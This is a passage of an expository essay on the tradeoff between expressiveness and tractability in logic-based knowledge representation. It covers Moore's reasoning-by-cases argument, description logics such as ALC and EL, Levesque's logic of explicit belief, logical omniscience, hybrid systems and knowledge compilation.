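Patrick Hayes defended the full language on different grounds, arguing in 1977 that logic suits knowledge representation because of its semantics. In Reichgelt's summary, people can work out what the sentences mean without referring to the program that reasons with them. Hayes later proposed writing down everyday knowledge about liquids, shapes and movement in first-order logic and dealing with efficiency afterwards. Levesque and Brachman agree about semantics but call it "somewhat naive" to expect a theorem prover and a few heuristics to make such a theory usable. They recommend first analysing the theory's logical form with the tradeoff between expressiveness and tractability in mind.

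*The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (Moore, 1982) replies to Allen Newell, who had told AI researchers that logic was a tool for analysing knowledge, not for reasoning with it. Moore's puzzle has the same form as the one about Jack, Anne and George. In a row of three blocks, the left one is green, the right one is blue, and the middle one's colour is unstated. Moore asks whether a green block is next to a block that is not green, and the answer is again yes.

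Moore argues that any system that solves such problems must be able to represent that something exists without identifying it, assume that a statement is either true or false, and reason by cases. A system with these abilities is using logic, whatever its designers call it. Incomplete information creates the need for them, so it can arise in any subject. For example, a physician considering two diagnoses does not have to choose between them if the treatment is the same. Medical expert systems of the time had special rules for some of these situations, but their designers had done the reasoning by cases themselves, so the programs failed in situations nobody had foreseen.

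Levesque and Brachman reply that people manage such problems only by switching into a special puzzle-solving mode, and that in ordinary reading they seem able to handle only a little disjunction. The evidence favours them here. Moore thought a moment's reflection was enough to solve his puzzle, yet most people get the one about Anne wrong. But this shows only that people rarely reason by cases, and a hospital may still want a program that does.

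Newell relied on the failure of the theorem provers of the 1960s, for which Moore also had an explanation. Moore argued that they applied the same search strategy to every sentence, although the best strategy depends on the sentence. For example, suppose a rule states that a person is Jewish if their mother is. A program that works backwards from the question of whether Ada is Jewish checks her mother, then her mother's mother, and never stops, but one that works forwards from the fact that her maternal grandmother is Jewish reaches Ada in two steps. Moore proposed letting authors mark the direction in which to use each rule, or having the program reason about its own strategy.

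Such advice can save a great deal of time on a particular KB. It cannot make entailment decidable, since Church's theorem applies to every strategy, including those a program finds on its own. Using it also means giving up the first premise, because somebody has to guide the reasoning.

### Accepting intractable but decidable languages

After Nebel proved that definitions make subsumption intractable even with only AND and ALL, Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka concluded that leaving out "or" and "not" would reduce expressive power without guaranteeing polynomial-time inference. They therefore restored both operators and studied ALC, whose subsumption problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete.

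They did not claim that complete reasoning in ALC would be fast. They argued that studying complete algorithms would show what the incomplete algorithms in existing systems missed, and so help people build better ones. The complete algorithms themselves became usable in practice once optimised reasoners such as FaCT appeared.

The critics' premise turned out to be too general, because Nebel's theorem applies to languages built on the ALL operator and does not carry over to EL. EL gives up expressiveness to make inference tractable, as Levesque and Brachman recommended, but it uses different operators from the ones they chose.

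### Keeping the language and weakening the inference

A designer can limit what the system infers instead of what people can write in its language. Nebel names several practical systems that do this, including James Allen's program for reasoning about time intervals. Levesque and Brachman had praised Allen's work as an excellent example of deliberately restricting a language. Allen's language could not express everything about time, yet his fast algorithm still missed some consequences of statements written in it. Marc Vilain and Henry Kautz showed in 1986 that finding all the consequences is NP-hard.

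Doyle and Patil defend incompleteness in general. Students use formulas whose consequences they do not understand, and people may add a fact to a KB even if the system cannot derive everything that follows from it. Doyle and Patil see no reason to treat definitions differently. But incompleteness is dangerous because users can mistake a missing answer for a negative one. If a search for emergency procedures omits an appendectomy, the user cannot tell from the results that it is missing.

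Levesque and Brachman complained that nobody could specify what an incomplete system would infer. A system that only looked up stored sentences would be easy to specify, but it would fail to find p ∨ q if the KB contained only q ∨ p. They wanted a kind of inference between retrieval and full inference, defined without reference to any program.

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) distinguishes a system's implicit beliefs from its explicit ones. The implicit beliefs are everything that its knowledge base (KB) entails. The explicit beliefs follow by a weaker logic, which replaces interpretations with *situations*. A situation can make a propositional letter true, false, both or neither, and ¬p counts as true whenever p is marked false, even if p is also marked true. A sentence is an explicit consequence of the KB if it is true in every situation where the whole KB is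 true.

Suppose the KB contains p and ¬p ∨ r, where p stands for "Ada has an allergy" and r for "Ada wears a wristband". In ordinary logic, the KB entails r. Consider a situation that makes p both true and false and gives r no value.

- p is true in it.
- ¬p is also true, so ¬p ∨ r is true.
- r is not true.

The KB therefore does not yield r as an explicit belief. The logic drops modus ponens, the step from p and p → r to r. In exchange, if a clerk records both that Ada may take penicillin and that she may not, the KB no longer yields every sentence as an explicit belief.

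If the KB and the query are both conjunctions of clauses, the query is explicitly believed exactly when each of its clauses contains all the literals of some KB clause. For example, p ∨ q yields q ∨ p ∨ s. If some query clause d fails this test, every KB clause has at least one literal that is not in d. Picking one such literal from each KB clause and making only those literals true gives a situation in which the whole KB is true and d is not. The test takes time at most proportional to the product of the lengths of the KB and the query.

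Deciding explicit consequence is coNP-hard again without clause form. Given a propositional formula φ in clause form, let the KB contain φ and the sentence p ∨ ¬p for each letter p, and let the query be "some letter is both true and false", written (p ∧ ¬p) ∨ (q ∧ ¬q) ∨ … . Any situation that makes the KB true and the query false must assign each letter exactly one truth value, so it is an ordinary truth assignment that satisfies φ. The query is therefore an explicit consequence of the KB exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Rewriting the query as an equivalent set of clauses over the same n letters would produce 2ⁿ clauses.

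A system that cannot infer that Ada wears a wristband is too weak for most purposes. Later logics of limited belief restore some of the missing inferences. The version that Yongmei Liu, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Levesque published in 2004 divides beliefs into levels. At level 0 the system applies unit propagation, which is enough to infer that Ada wears a wristband. At level k it may also split into cases up to k times. The belief that Ben wears a wristband is at level 1, because the system has to consider his two possible allergies separately. For any fixed k, reasoning in the propositional version takes polynomial time, although the exponent grows with k.

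Doyle and Patil had similarly proposed that representation languages allow a few small uses of "or" instead of omitting it. People understand nested clauses only to a depth of three or four, but no one concludes that English should ban them.

### Logical omniscience

Philosophers met the same problem when they modelled belief. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge and belief, published in 1962, describes a believer by the set of possible worlds that fit its beliefs. The believer accepts whatever is true in all of these worlds, and so accepts every logical consequence of what it believes, a property called logical omniscience. Anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would also accept every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved.

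In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak used complexity theory to argue that rationality requires only some of the appropriate inferences, and that a theory of rationality should take account of which ones are feasible for the creature making them. For example, a truth table for checking the consistency of 138 logically independent beliefs would have 2¹³⁸ rows. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than 20 billion years to finish.

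His example shows only that truth tables are hopeless for the task, since solvers routinely handle formulas with far more than 138 letters. The general argument relies on the coNP-completeness of entailment, which concerns the hardest cases. That is enough to refute the claim that every rational believer must accept *every* consequence of their beliefs, but it leaves open how many they should accept. Evnine argues in *The Universality of Logic* that a rational creature must have some logical abilities. A theory that classed those abilities as too difficult for some creature could not be describing a rational one. If modus ponens is among them, nothing that reasons only by Levesque's logic of explicit belief is rational.

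The believer in that logic is also still omniscient in a weaker sense, accepting every consequence the weaker logic allows. A stricter approach counts only the sentences in the belief base as explicit beliefs and everything deducible from them as implicit. This separation does not make implicit belief easier to compute. Lorini and Romero's *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* gives polynomial-space satisfiability tests for several such logics, covering many agents with beliefs about one another.

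### Hybrid systems and knowledge compilation

Levesque and Brachman suggested that one system could combine several languages, each with its own reasoning method. In Krypton, a fast procedure for subsumption assisted a general theorem prover. Suppose a mother is defined as a woman with at least one child, and the KB contains Mother(ada) and the clause ¬Woman(x) ∨ Eligible(x). Ordinary resolution cannot resolve Mother(ada) directly against ¬Woman(x), so it needs extra steps that use the definition. Krypton's prover could use the fact that "woman" subsumes "mother" to derive Eligible(ada) in one step. Today's SMT solvers use a similar design, in which a SAT solver calls specialised procedures for arithmetic and equality. Hybrid design speeds up the parts that have specialised methods, but if one component accepts full first-order logic, entailment for the whole system is still undecidable.

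Knowledge compilation keeps the propositional language but does the hard computation before any queries arrive, by converting the KB into a form that makes answers easy to find. One such form lists the KB's *prime implicates*, the clauses it entails that would stop being entailed if any literal were removed. Ben's KB, p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ r and ¬q ∨ r, has two of them, p ∨ q and r. The KB entails a clause exactly when the clause contains all the literals of some prime implicate (or contains both a letter and its negation). Apart from the exception in parentheses, this is the test for explicit belief, which becomes complete once the KB is in this form.

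However, a KB can have exponentially many prime implicates, and probably no other compiled form avoids the problem in general. For example, a KB could contain a clause ¬s ∨ c for each three-literal clause c over n letters, with a different switch letter s each time. Making the right switches true produces any 3-SAT formula over those n letters, so a compact compiled version of this single KB would let a program decide all those formulas quickly. Complexity theorists consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP.

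In 1991, Bart Selman and Henry Kautz proposed compiling a KB into two approximations made of Horn clauses, one weaker than the KB and one stronger. The KB entails every query that the weaker approximation entails, and it does not entail any query that the stronger one fails to entail. In the example about Ben, the weaker approximation is r, and either p ∧ r or q ∧ r can serve as the stronger one. With p ∧ r, the system can quickly answer yes to r and no to q. The approximations cannot settle p ∨ q, because p ∧ r entails it and r does not. The system must then return to the original KB or report that the answer is unknown.
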